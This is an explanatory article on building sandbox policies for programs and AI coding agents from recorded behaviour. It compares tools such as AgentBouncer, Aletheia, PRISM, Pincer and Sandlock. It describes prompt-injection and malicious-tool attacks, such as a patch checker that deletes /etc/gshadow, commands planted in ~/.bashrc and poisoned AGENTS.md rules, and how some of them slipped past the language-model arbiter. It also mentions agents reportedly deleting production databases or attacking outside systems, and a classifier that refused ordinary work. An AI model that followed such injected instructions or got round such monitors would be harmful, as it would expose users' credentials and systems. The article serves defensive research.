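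SELinux has few results for the game because an existing rule on the test machines prevented 22 participants from creating a policy. The researchers noticed the fault only late in the study.

The last row includes machines where the participant never enforced a policy. In their discussion, Schreuders and colleagues compare 74% for AppArmor, which includes those machines, with 6% for FBAC-LSM, which excludes them. The difference is still large when both systems are counted the same way. With those machines included, the figures are 74% for AppArmor and 23% for FBAC-LSM. Without them, FBAC-LSM's figure is 6% (two of 32 policies) and AppArmor's is at least 63%, because at most 11 of the 28 exposed machines could have lacked an enforced policy, which leaves at least 17 of 27.

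With AppArmor, most people who finished a policy for the game approved a rule that let it read the system's password file. Some clicked "Allow" as fast as they could, which probably explains AppArmor's shorter times. Even some security professionals and Linux administrators noticed nothing suspicious. Participants also made the opposite mistake of denying things the programs needed. The Opera browser didn't run at all under 11 of its 25 AppArmor policies.

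Mining did better with Opera, which behaved normally during the recording. Among the 23 people who enforced an Opera policy with both systems, the AppArmor policies left an average of 4.7 of 23 sensitive resources exposed, compared with 7.8 for FBAC-LSM. AppArmor did better partly because some of its policies stopped Opera from running, but Schreuders and colleagues accept that learned rules give adequate protection if the program behaves well during the recording.

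FBAC-LSM's results also show that a statement of intention can be wrong. Its "Web Browser" description mistakenly gave Opera access to Firefox's files, so nearly every participant's policy had the same fault. For the game, the tool suggested "Network Game" as well as "Game", although people played it on one keyboard. Half of the enforced policies allowed outgoing connections, probably because participants accepted that suggestion.

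The study doesn't isolate the effect of stating a purpose, because FBAC-LSM also had a different interface and enforced new policies by default, while the other tools could leave them switched off. The researchers were testing their own system, although they didn't tell the participants. The study also didn't include seccomp lists or administrators reviewing a program they knew well. It is good evidence that ordinary users can't be relied on to spot malicious behaviour in a series of learned rules, but weaker evidence about expert review.

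### Where intention can come from

An owner can write down what the program is for before looking at any recording. For the thumbnail service, a requirement might be:

> The service reads uploaded photographs and writes thumbnails. It repairs damaged thumbnails after a crash. It contacts no other machine and starts no other program. One user's photographs never appear in another user's thumbnails.

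The owner can compare this requirement with the mined policy. The policy allows `socket`, but the service should contact no other machine, so the owner can investigate the connection and block it. The requirement also covers repairs after a crash. If no training run included one, the owner knows which test to add, and that test will show that the service needs `ftruncate`.

The sentence about users rules out Anna's theft, but neither the seccomp filter nor the AppArmor profile can enforce it while one process handles everyone's photographs. The owner could instead run a separate copy of the service for each user, each with a profile that allows access only to that user's folders. This takes more work, and nothing in the recording would have suggested it.

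A written requirement can be wrong or incomplete too. In the X11 experiment, the three harmless violations showed that the manual's rule didn't apply to every use of the selection mechanism, and Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual needed clarifying. When a requirement and a recording conflict, somebody who knows what the program should do has to resolve the conflict.

Without a written requirement, the owner can decide on each rule as the tool proposes it, but only if they know what the rule is for. The name `socket` tells them little about that. If the prompt explained that the crash reporter was trying to contact its maker's server, both companies in the first example could answer correctly, one with "deny" and the other with "allow". Most recorders don't collect this information, so somebody would have to investigate each unexplained entry.

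Either approach is practical for a thumbnail service because its purpose rarely changes, but an AI agent's purpose can change with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that controls a web browser. The user first asks it to comment on an issue in GitLab, a website for managing software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The agent needs permission to post for the first task but only to read for the second, so a policy recorded during the first would let it post comments during the second.

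## Does a recorded policy work for a coding agent?

Much of what a coding agent does is the same in every task, such as starting a shell, loading libraries and reading source files, and a recording captures those operations well. The rest is harder to record because the agent chooses its commands as it runs, and a new task often needs files or servers that no earlier task used. Some sandboxes for agents include a recorder anyway, and one study has tested how an agent performs under a short fixed profile.

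### Two routes to the same repair

A coding agent consists of a language model and a fairly simple program around it. The program sends the model the task, the model replies with a command, and the program runs the command and sends back the output. The model then chooses the next command, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) studied an agent of this kind called mini-swe-agent, which can run any shell command, and gave it up to 40 cycles per task.

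Static analysis reveals little about which system calls a coding agent will make, for the same reasons as with a developer's shell. A recording does capture the calls the agent made, but only for one of the many paths it could take.

Suppose the owner of the thumbnail service asks an agent to fix a bug that turns some thumbnails on their side. Two runs might go like this:

| Operation | First run | Second run |
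|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | yes | yes |
| Edit a source file | yes | yes |
| Run the test suite | yes | yes |
| Write a trial script in `/tmp` | no | yes |
| Download another image library for comparison | no | yes |

Both runs fix the bug. A policy recorded from the first would block two operations in the second.

The same request can lead to different commands in different runs because a language model usually generates its words partly at random. Small differences then grow, since the output of each command affects which command comes next. Joos and Pradel point out that an agent has to adapt its plan to feedback such as a failed test, and that the reason for an operation may become clear only several steps later.

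Switching models can also change the agent's behaviour, even when nothing else on the machine has changed. Joos and Pradel's agent solved 73% of the 85 programming tasks in their study with GPT-5.6 Luna and 87% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In each case, the model that ran the agent also supervised it, so the agent's choices may not explain the whole difference. Still, an owner who switches models has good reason to doubt a policy recorded with the old one.

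How much this matters depends on how broad the rules are. A policy that allows reading and writing anywhere in the project's folder and in `/tmp` covers both runs above, except for the download. Downloads are harder to cover with a broad rule, because a rule that allows connections to any server also lets an attacker send files to their own server.

Unlike most programs, an agent can look for a way around a denial. If the policy blocks a download, the model reads the error message and may test its repair with the library it already has. A false denial might waste a minute of the owner's time, or it might lead the agent to submit a repair it hasn't properly tested.

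### The right policy changes with the task

Because an agent's purpose can change with each request, each task has its own intended set. Let C be the operations that every task needs, and let T₁, T₂ and so on be the extra operations for each task. After *n* recorded tasks, the mined policy is:

P = C ∪ T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

For the next task, the intended set is C ∪ Tₙ₊₁. The false denials are the operations in Tₙ₊₁ that no earlier task needed, and the excess permissions are the operations that earlier tasks needed but this one doesn't. Each new recording can add excess permissions, even if the agent did only what it was meant to in every run. Extra recordings of intended behaviour add none for the thumbnail service, because its intended set stays the same.

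Joos and Pradel give the example of `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the Bash shell runs when a user opens a terminal. If the user asks the agent to add a directory to the `PATH`, the list of places where the shell looks for programs, the agent should be able to append a line to this file. If the user asks the agent to update the README, a project's introductory text, the agent has no reason to touch the file. An attacker would want to change it, because a command planted there runs each time the user opens a terminal.

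They also contrast installing a system utility with documenting a code change, since the first may need much more privileged access. With one task of each kind, the intended sets look roughly like this:

| Task | Write to the project | Append to `~/.bashrc` | Install system files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the README | yes | no | no |
| Add a directory to the `PATH` | no | yes | no |
| Install a utility | no | no | yes |

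A policy recorded from all three tasks allows all three operations in every later run. When the agent next updates a README, it has two permissions it doesn't need, and both would be useful to an attacker. If the fourth task is to fetch data from a company server, the policy still blocks the fetch.

Joos and Pradel's system avoids carrying permissions over in this way. It keeps each decision only until the task ends, because another task may need different operations and deserve a different degree of trust.

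An owner could use the Good-Turing method to estimate how often a new task will need something unrecorded, but the method assumes that future tasks come from the same collection as the recorded ones. From twenty repairs to Python projects, the owner can predict little about the first task in a Rust project, which uses a different compiler, package servers and folders for temporary files.

### Greywall's templates

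As with the developer's shell, a list of system-call names for an agent would have to be very permissive, so recorders for agents focus on files. Greyhaven's *Greywall*, an open-source sandbox, restricts a command to the current directory by default. It sends the command's network traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections, and the user can allow or deny connections on a live dashboard.

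Most agents also need files outside the current directory, such as their own settings. Greywall can find these with a recording:

```
greywall --learning -- opencode
greywall templates show opencode
greywall -- opencode
```

The first command runs OpenCode, a coding agent, and traces its file access with `strace` on Linux or `eslogger` on macOS. Greywall then writes a configuration template. The second command displays the template for the user to check. The third runs OpenCode again, and Greywall loads the template automatically, even if the user hasn't looked at it.

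In this example the template is named after the agent, and the last command doesn't identify the task. If the user recorded OpenCode adding a directory to the `PATH`, the template might include write access to `~/.bashrc`, and the same template would load when OpenCode later updates a README. A careful user could record only a simple task, so that the template covers little beyond the agent's own files, and then grant further access by hand.

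The template doesn't cover network connections, which probably change more from task to task than anything else an agent does. This avoids fixing them in advance, but somebody has to be at the dashboard when the agent needs to connect to a new server.

Greywall's configuration can also contain rules that would not come from a recording. The sample file denies reading private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and `.env` files, which often contain passwords. It also blocks `git push` and `npm publish`, which send code to other people. These rules reflect what the owner wants and would make sense even if the agent had never tried these operations.

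### Why nono moved its recording inside the sandbox

nono is another open-source sandbox for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, it comes from nolabs, a company that Luke Hinds co-founded after building Sigstore, a widely used system for checking where software comes from. nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, two kernel features that take permissions away from a process for the rest of its life.

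An early roadmap for nono included a command, `nono learn`, that would trace a program's system calls and generate a minimal profile. In version 0.47.0, the command first showed a warning that the program would run "WITHOUT any sandbox restrictions" and with full access to the user's system. It then prompted the user to confirm, with "no" as the default answer.

If the user agreed, nono traced the program's file access and network activity, showed the changes it proposed, and offered to save them in a new profile or add them to an existing one. If the existing profile was the user's own, the default answer was "yes" unless the changes included what nono calls policy overrides. A user who kept pressing Enter would therefore expand the profile after each recording.

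nono's developers later deprecated the command. The message in nono dates this to version 0.50.1, although the release notes for nono list the change under 0.52.0, and it gives version 1.0.0 as the target for removal. It tells users to switch to `nono run`, which "keeps the command sandboxed, reports denials, and offers to save profile updates". That comparison is the closest the message comes to giving a reason.

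Version 0.62.0 still includes the old recorder. On a Mac, `nono learn` only prints instructions for using `nono run` unless the user adds the option `--trace`. On Linux, it shows the warnings and then still runs the program without restrictions.

Recording an agent inside the sandbox is clearly safer. If the agent tries to read a private key during the recording, the attempt fails and appears in the report. With the old command, the agent would have read the key before the user found out.

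A list of denials differs from a trace of everything that happened. An ordinary program may stop at its first denial, so the user has to rerun it to find the next missing permission. An agent may instead try several other ways to do the same thing, each of which causes another denial. The list could then suggest four new permissions when the agent needs only one.

Some denials don't require a new permission. Joos and Pradel found that `ls` and similar commands often try to open `/etc/passwd` to look up the names of file owners. If the sandbox denies this, the commands show a number instead and carry on. Someone who approves every reported denial would give the agent access to the file anyway. In the study by Schreuders and colleagues, most people who finished an AppArmor policy for a game approved access to that file.

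A user can also start from someone else's profile. The README for nolabs' *nono* describes ready-made profiles for popular agents. The one for OpenCode allows reading and writing in the current directory but hides SSH keys, cloud credentials and the rest of the disk. The user can then correct the profile using reports from `nono run` instead of building a policy entirely from observed behaviour.

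### A test with 60 fixed rules

Joos and Pradel's study comes closest to testing a recorded policy on a coding agent. It used 85 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. A task counts as solved if the agent's changes pass tests that the agent hasn't seen.

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer starts with the same 60-rule profile for every task. They based the profile on which parts of the system they considered trustworthy, how Unix systems usually arrange their files, and which system calls they observed while running a coding agent. For example, it allows programs in `/bin` to run and libraries in `/lib` to be read. Each rule covers everything below its directory. A language model normally decides on requests that the profile doesn't cover.

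Running even a small command such as `ls` produces many system calls, and an average task without an attack required 28,167 decisions. The profile settled 96.69% of them, which left about 930 per task. Joos and Pradel then removed the language model and denied everything outside the profile:

| Result | Profile with language model | Profile alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 72.94% | 8.24% |
| Harmless commands with at least one denial | 3.42% | 45.71% |
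| Harmless commands that failed because of a denial | 0.25% | 13.91% |
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 340 | 10.59% | 0% |

The first three rows come from runs without an attack. The agent solved 62 of 85 tasks with the language model's help and 7 with the profile alone.

The profile failed because it had no rule for writing to the project's files. The agent could read the code and work out a repair, but it couldn't save the repair to the project. In the seven solved tasks, it submitted a patch (a text file describing changes to code) without changing the project. It solved no tasks if only repairs written to the source code count.

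So a policy can allow nearly 97% of an agent's operations and still prevent almost all useful work. Most of those operations are routine, and a single missing rule can block the step the task depends on. An owner who judges a recorded policy by the share of operations it covers could easily miss this.

Other recorded profiles might not do as badly. This one was only partly based on observed calls, and a recording of any ordinary repair would have included a write to the project. Greywall and the nolabs profile for OpenCode both allow access to the current directory from the start. A 61st rule allowing this access might have restored much of the agent's success, but Joos and Pradel didn't test one.

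The perfect score against attacks may overstate the policy's protection, since an attack can also fail because the agent never gets far enough to trigger it. With the profile alone, the agent often stopped requesting commands after repeated failures. Elsewhere in the study, one defence avoided an attack only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless commands, so the agent never used the malicious tool.

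A profile that allowed writing to the project would probably still stop many of the 340 attacks, since they often targeted password files, credentials or remote servers. But it would let an attacker change the project's code. If another machine later builds and tests that code automatically, the attacker's changes could run there, outside the agent's sandbox.

Joos and Pradel conclude that no fixed policy suits open-ended work on arbitrary projects. A policy broad enough for every task would allow operations, such as appending to `~/.bashrc`, that are harmful in some of them. They accept that a fixed policy may be enough if the tasks follow a known pattern. An agent that updates the same project's libraries every night might be a good candidate, because its intended operations hardly change and the owner can record many runs.

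### When the recording contains an attack

An attack can end up in any program's recording, but the risk is bigger for a coding agent, which routinely reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code. Any of these can contain a *prompt injection*, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

Joos and Pradel tested prompt injections and three other kinds of attack: a tool that secretly does more than described, a malicious script already on the machine, and malicious project code that runs with the project's tests. Without supervision, the attacks succeeded in 338 of 340 runs.

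An agent is just as unprotected during a recording with the old `nono learn`. If one of these attacks is present, the recording will almost certainly contain the attack's operations, and a policy built from that recording may allow them in future. The figure doesn't show how often this would happen, because the researchers planted an attack in each of those runs.

One of their malicious tools was presented as a way to check whether a patch was valid. It did check the patch, but it also deleted `/etc/gshadow`, which stores password data for groups of users. In a recording, that deletion would be one operation among thousands. A recorder that turns file operations into rules could then give the agent permanent write access to the file, which would already have been deleted during the recording.

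An agent can also do harm without an attacker. Joos and Pradel cite reports of agents that deleted production databases, tried to wipe users' computers, or attacked outside systems during security evaluations by OpenAI and Anthropic. Behavior in those evaluations is weak evidence of how often an agent would attack outside systems during everyday programming.

Even a low rate matters if the owner combines many recordings. Suppose a share *r* of runs contains at least one operation that the owner would not want to allow. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* recordings include at least one such run is:

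1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The rates in this table are made up to show the effect:

| Share of bad runs | 1 recording | 10 recordings | 50 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 8% | 8% | 57% | 98% |

Coding agents' behavior varies so much that a useful policy needs many recordings, but each extra recording increases the risk of including something harmful.

An owner could keep only the operations that appear in at least two recordings. This would remove a harmful operation that appears in only one recording, but it would also remove legitimate rare ones, such as the connection to a Rust package server if only one recorded task involved Rust. The rule also fails if the same malicious code runs every time, such as code in a library that all the projects use.

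Recording in a disposable container with fake credentials prevents most of the damage. Joos and Pradel ran their attacks this way, with decoy files and servers they controlled. The recording may still contain harmful operations, but decoys make some of them easier to spot. If the task was to update a README and the agent opened a fake private key, the owner has reason to investigate before using the policy.

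A write to `~/.bashrc` is harder to judge afterwards, because the reviewer also needs to know what the user asked for and what the agent wrote.

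## What can be used for agents instead of a policy recorded once?

A recording of an agent's operations doesn't include what the user asked for, so it can't show which operations the next request will justify. The alternatives get that information from other places:

| Approach | Where the statement of intention comes from | When the decision happens |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each operation | The user's current request | Just before the operation runs |
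| Withdraw a permission and see whether the task still works | A sample task and its tests | Before the real work starts |
| Derive permissions from declarations or past decisions | The tool's developer, or the user's earlier requests and approvals | Before the run, or when the agent needs a resource |
| Set a fixed boundary and tighten it inside | The owner's rules and the program that runs the agent | Before and during the run |

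### Judging each operation against the task

With only its fixed profile, AgentBouncer blocked nearly all useful work, as the previous section described. In normal use, a language model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter, decides on requests that the profile doesn't cover. A seccomp filter pauses the agent's system calls for files, networking, processes and starting programs, and passes them to AgentBouncer. The kernel carries out a call only if AgentBouncer allows it.

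The malicious tool `validate_patch`, which checks a patch and also deletes `/etc/gshadow`, shows how this works:

1. The agent calls the tool. AgentBouncer receives the user's task, the tool's description and the agent's stated reason for the call.
2. The tool opens `/dev/null`, a special file that discards whatever a program writes to it. A rule in the profile allows this, so the call proceeds without the arbiter.
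3. The tool tries to delete `/etc/gshadow` with `unlink`. AgentBouncer finds no earlier decision on this request, no rule in the profile and no earlier approval for the whole directory.
4. The arbiter receives the request along with the information from the first step. It denies the deletion as harmful and unrelated to checking a patch.
5. The deletion fails with a permission error. AgentBouncer saves the decision for the rest of the run and adds a note about the denial to the tool's output. The agent continues and solves its task.

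The arbiter checks whether an operation is necessary and whether it is safe. It denies anything unsafe, even if the task seems to need it, and allows anything that is safe and clearly necessary. The less clear the need, the more certain the arbiter has to be that the operation is safe. An agent can therefore write a trial script in `/tmp` before it is clear whether the script will be useful.

A `connect` call contains only an address and a port, so installing a package and sending a stolen file can look the same. AgentBouncer routes web traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, so the arbiter also gets the full web address and the data the agent is trying to send. One attack tried to read a configuration file and upload it to an unfamiliar server. The arbiter allowed the read in three of the four versions of this attack but denied the upload in all four.

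With AgentBouncer, 36 of 340 attacks (10.59%) succeeded, compared with 99.41% against an unsupervised agent. In runs without an attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. Each of the 85 tasks counts for about 1.2 percentage points, so this difference is probably due to chance.

The arbiter made an average of only 7.8 decisions per task. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the profile and the saved decisions, it would have judged 28,164 requests per task, which would have cost about $13 and added more than 25 hours of waiting. Even with those shortcuts, tasks took 79% longer, an average of 108 seconds instead of 60. This delay matters more when someone is waiting for the result than when a company runs agents overnight.

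Joos and Pradel also tested defences that examine other evidence or act at another time:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Fixed rules about tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Language model that compares tool calls with a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| Safety classifier for each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| Monitor that kills a process after a harmful event | 33.82% | 76.47% |
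| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |

The safety classifier stopped almost as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but mostly by refusing ordinary work. The monitor examined programs' actions only after they happened, and in 24 attacks the full damage was done by the time it killed the process. Joos and Pradel had to adapt some of these defences to their agent, so the original versions might do better in the settings they were designed for.

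### What the arbiter gets wrong

Most of the 36 successful attacks were small steps that didn't look harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Of 20 attempts to plant a command in `~/.bashrc`, 5 succeeded. The request sent to the arbiter specified which file the agent would change but not what it would write. Joos and Pradel suggest including the new text in the request.

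Two attacks succeeded because of saved approvals. In one run, the arbiter let a search command read a file about the machine's processors and extended the approval to everything below `/sys`, a directory of system information. A malicious tool later read a kernel setting there without another decision. The setting was harmless, but a broad approval, like a wildcard in AppArmor, covers files that nobody has considered, and in another directory it could expose something more valuable.

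The user's request can also contain an attacker's instructions. Attacks that added instructions to the task description succeeded 14.12% of the time, twice the rate of the other attacks. This can happen when a user pastes a stranger's bug report into the prompt. The arbiter then treats the stranger's text as part of what the user intends, and Joos and Pradel describe separating the two as an open problem.

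Some of the intention also comes from AgentBouncer's designers. They instruct the arbiter to deny access to `/etc/passwd` unless the task explicitly requires it, which probably explains many of the unnecessary denials of `ls`. An owner who disagrees with such an instruction can change it, but must know it exists.

### Withdrawing a permission to see what happens

Another way to find out whether an agent needs a permission is to remove it and rerun the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to check repository rules, files such as `AGENTS.md` that tell coding agents how to work on a project. An attacker who can edit one of these files can add their own instructions.

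In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename the function `calculateTotal` to `calculate_total`. The repository's rules tell the agent first to upload the file `artifact.tar` to another machine with the copying program `scp`. Aletheia tests this as follows:

1. A language model turns the upload instruction into three permissions: read the archive, run `scp` and connect to the other machine.
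2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions, plus the basic access needed to edit the code.
3. Aletheia restores the project and runs the task again without permission to connect. The agent still receives the instruction to upload the file, but the sandbox blocks the connection.
4. The same tests check the code from both runs. They check that the new name works, the old one is gone and the function still gives the right results.
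5. Aletheia repeats the restricted run for each of the other two permissions, restoring the rest each time.

If C is the full set of permissions and C − p is the set without permission p, Aletheia calls p unnecessary when:

- the code from the run with C passes the tests
- the code from the run with C − p passes the tests
- the sandbox for C − p allows strictly less than the sandbox for C.

The last condition is needed because permissions can overlap. If the agent may read the whole project folder, withdrawing a separate permission to read `artifact.tar` changes nothing, so a successful run afterwards does not show whether the agent needed the file.

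The tests have to be independent of the rules file. Otherwise, an attacker could write in that file that the job is complete only after the upload, and a test based on that sentence would make the connection look necessary.

One run that produces correct code without the permission is enough to show that the agent didn't need it for this task. But the agent might need it for another task, such as publishing a new release, which might require connecting to another machine. The conclusion also depends on the tests, which may omit something the developer cares about.

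A failed run is harder to interpret because the agent may have needed the permission, chosen a bad plan, or run out of time. Shi and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from failures.

Aletheia flagged all 314 rules files that contained attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones. On the harmless files, a test took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents on average. These are good results, but every test used the same model and the same task, renaming one function. That task needs very little access, so almost anything an attacker asks for will be unnecessary for it.

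The low number of false alarms is harder to explain. A harmless rule about downloading packages would also be unnecessary for renaming a function, so Aletheia should flag it. Perhaps most of the harmless files needed only the basic access. Aletheia also doesn't flag a file if the agent fails the task with full permissions. Tests with more varied tasks would show how often Aletheia flags rules that developers need for other work.

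### From one task to many

PRISM, by Luo and colleagues, also withdraws access and observes the result, but it builds policies for whole groups of similar tasks. It controls which tools an agent may use, such as one that reads files in cloud storage, and doesn't restrict individual system calls. It measures the need for a tool as a difference between two probabilities:

need = Pr(success with the tool) − Pr(success without it)

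In one example, an assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05, so its need for that tool was 0.88. Removing the command terminal made no clear difference. The assistant had used the terminal to search the logs in 31% of its unrestricted runs, but when the terminal was unavailable, it read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead. A policy based on how often the assistant used each tool would have kept the terminal, which is probably the most useful of these tools to an attacker.

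Testing every combination of 47 tools would take about 140 trillion experiments. PRISM instead runs 512 experiments for each collection of test tasks and trains a model to predict the results of the rest. The predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, but 81.4% when 60% to 80% of them were. The finished policies keep about 10 of 46 tools on average, which puts them in the range where predictions were less accurate.

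With these policies, agents completed 78.2% of their tasks, compared with 79.4% when they had every tool. In a separate test with prompt injections, the agent carried out a high-risk action in 6.1% of cases, down from 58.2%. The experiments used simulated environments and older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may find other ways to do a task when a tool is missing, and so need different tools.

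An agent gets its tools before it starts, so PRISM has to match a new task to a group using only the task's description. If the match is uncertain, PRISM allows only the tools that the two most likely groups share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions. Unfamiliar kinds of tasks would presumably lead to more questions.

### When two minimal policies both work

Removal tests can find a policy from which nothing more can go, but there may be several. Suppose the user wants to know which version of the image library the thumbnail service uses. The answer is in a file in the project folder, and the agent has two tools that can read it:

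| Tool | Read the project | Change the project | Read the rest of the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project editor | yes | yes | no |
| Disk viewer | yes | no | yes |

The agent can answer with either tool, so Aletheia's method would classify each as unnecessary. If the owner withdrew both, the agent couldn't read the file. Shi and colleagues point out this problem for two interchangeable editing tools, and they don't claim that their method finds a smallest set.

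An owner who withdraws tools one at a time and keeps them withdrawn will end up with either the editor or the viewer, depending on the order, as with the interchangeable calls `accept` and `accept4`. Both results are minimal, since the agent needs at least one tool. Neither is smaller than the other, because the editor can change files and the viewer can read private ones. The owner should choose the viewer if worried about sabotage, or the editor if worried about theft.

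Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, searched the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services for tasks with more than one minimal set of permissions. A set is minimal if it is enough for the task and no other sufficient set allows only part of what it allows. Xu found more than one minimal set for between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, and for 3.2% of the tasks for Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures don't show how often agents face such a choice in practice. They also cover online services, and the rates for files and system calls could be quite different.

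One of the Google cases resembles the two tools above. A program that needs to read information about a project in the BigQuery database can use either of two permissions:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first has fewer operations and services, and the second has fewer operations that can change something. The task doesn't determine which matters more.

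Permissions with the same risk rating can give access to very different amounts of a service. Microsoft gives most of its permissions a risk level from 1 to 4. One task can be done with either of two level 4 permissions, but one gives access to 355 parts of the service and the other to only 11.

Leaving the choice to a language model doesn't solve the problem either. Xu gave six models lists that mixed minimal permission sets with larger ones, and told them to choose the set that allowed the least beyond the task. The models picked a minimal set in 99% of cases, but in 22.1% of cases another option on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions.

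PRISM does something similar by producing several policies that it scores about equally. In the bug-report example, an administrator chose one that let the assistant comment on existing reports but not create new ones. That result is puzzling, because removing the tool for creating reports had cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.08. A reviewer should check that the assistant can still do its job under each policy.

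### Permissions from developers and past decisions

A tool's developer may know what access the tool needs. The source code can show that a tool reads files or contacts websites, but often not which ones, because that depends on what the agent requests. AgentBound restricts tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. According to Joos and Pradel, AgentBound requires developers to narrow each tool server's permissions to specific directories and web addresses for the tasks the server supports.

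A declaration like this could have stopped `validate_patch` if it had listed only the project folder. But an attacker who writes a malicious tool can also write its declaration, so somebody else has to check it. A reviewer would probably question why a patch checker needs to write to `/etc`. A general-purpose tool such as a shell is harder to judge because it may need access to almost anything.

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) relies on the user's own history instead. A separate language model, the "digital twin", answers the agent's requests for files and other resources in the user's place. It receives the user's current and earlier prompts and the permissions the user approved in the past. Each permission it grants lasts until the task ends.

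Prompts and approvals don't always identify the files a task needs. For example, the prompt "Summarize my tax documents" doesn't include the documents' location. Pincer therefore also records which files the agent used for each earlier task. The twin can infer from these records that tax documents are usually in `/taxes`.

These records make the twin easier to deceive, because an attacker may control the file names. For example, a stranger could add a file named `taxreturn2025-corrected.txt` to a software project the user shares with others. The agent may mistake it for the user's tax return and request to read it, and a twin that relies on the name may approve the request.

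Pincer prevents this by replacing each part of a path with a code that depends on a secret key. For example, `this/is/path` might become `a3321a/ddd9dd/77a111`. The same name always gets the same code, so the twin can still tell that a file is in a directory the agent has used for taxes before, but not that a file in another directory has "tax" in its name. An ordinary hash, which uses no secret key, might not work as well because the model could have learned the published hashes of common words.

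Some decisions depend on a file's contents, which may include a prompt injection. Pincer therefore has the twin vote three times, and grants access only if all three votes agree:

| Vote | Information it uses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| First | Prompts, approvals, and coded versions of the request and earlier accesses | Decide without text that an attacker could have written |
| Second | The same, plus the file's contents, the agent's reason and its earlier requests | Apply rules about contents, such as denying files with passwords |
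| Third | The same as the first, plus a policy that the twin drafted when the task began | Notice if the task is gradually expanding |

An instruction hidden in a file might cause the twin to approve access in the second vote, but it can't affect the first. Rathee and colleagues prove that Pincer never grants a request that the first vote would deny. The first vote could still be wrong, and they don't claim otherwise.

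The twin drafts the policy for the third vote using real file names, because coded names hide useful information along with misleading text. Rathee and colleagues report that using real names cut the success rate of attacks from 40% to 20%. However, a misleading name can then influence the third vote, so they keep that vote separate.

The twin partly learns from observed behaviour, so it has some of the problems of a mined policy. Its records include every access, whether the user, an automatic check or the twin itself approved it. If the twin wrongly lets the agent read a private folder once, the record may make the next request for that folder look normal. Although the codes hide the folder's name, the record still shows that the agent has used it before.

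Rathee and colleagues also assume that users make safe decisions. A twin that learned from hasty approvals, like those in the study by Schreuders and colleagues, would repeat the users' mistakes. But it would ask users less often, so they might consider each remaining question more carefully.

### A fixed boundary with adjustments inside it

An agent's owner often knows some rules in advance, such as that the agent should never read private SSH keys. Other rules depend on what the agent is doing at the time. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) has the kernel enforce the fixed rules through Landlock and seccomp, and sends only the other decisions to a supervisor program while the agent works.

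Installing a package and then testing it shows why this helps. The installation needs the network, but the tests often don't. A single fixed policy has to allow the network for both or for neither. With Sandlock, the owner can proceed like this:

1. The fixed rules let the agent change the project and connect to the package server, and deny access to everything private.
2. The agent runs `npm install`, which downloads the packages.
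3. The agent starts the tests. Sandlock pauses the `execve` call and passes the program's name and arguments to a function that the owner has written.
4. The function withdraws network access for the rest of the run, and the tests begin.

If malicious code in one of the packages runs during the tests, it can't send anything out. This resembles the phase-based filters for servers, except that the owner's function can use information about the current task, such as which tool the agent has called.

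The function can miss the change of phase. If it waits for a particular test program to start, a hostile program can run under another name, and the function may never withdraw the network access. Wang and Zheng therefore treat the name only as a signal and rely on the fixed rules to contain an attack. In this example, an attacker who avoids the switch can still connect only to the package server.

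They also leave decisions about file paths to the fixed rules. If a supervisor checks a path and then lets the original call continue, another thread could change the path before the kernel uses it. Seccomp filters have the same problem with file names. Anyone who builds a judge for individual system calls has to prevent this too.

Sandlock can also hold back an agent's file changes until the run ends. The owner can then review them and apply or discard them. This would help with `~/.bashrc`, because the owner would see the exact line the agent wanted to add and could compare it with the request. It works less well for an agent that changes hundreds of files, and it can't undo messages the agent has already sent.

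Another option is to split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage could read private files without network access, while another could use the network but receive only what the first stage passes to it. Even if a prompt injection takes over the second stage, that stage still can't open the private files. The owner still has to check what passes between the stages, since the first could pass on something private by mistake.

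A fixed boundary also works with the other approaches. AgentBouncer's profile can contain rules that deny an operation regardless of the arbiter's decision, although Joos and Pradel used none in their tests. A rule against writing to `~/.bashrc` would have stopped the five attacks that succeeded there. It would also prevent the agent from adding a directory to the user's `PATH`, so the owner would have to lift the rule for that task or edit the file by hand.
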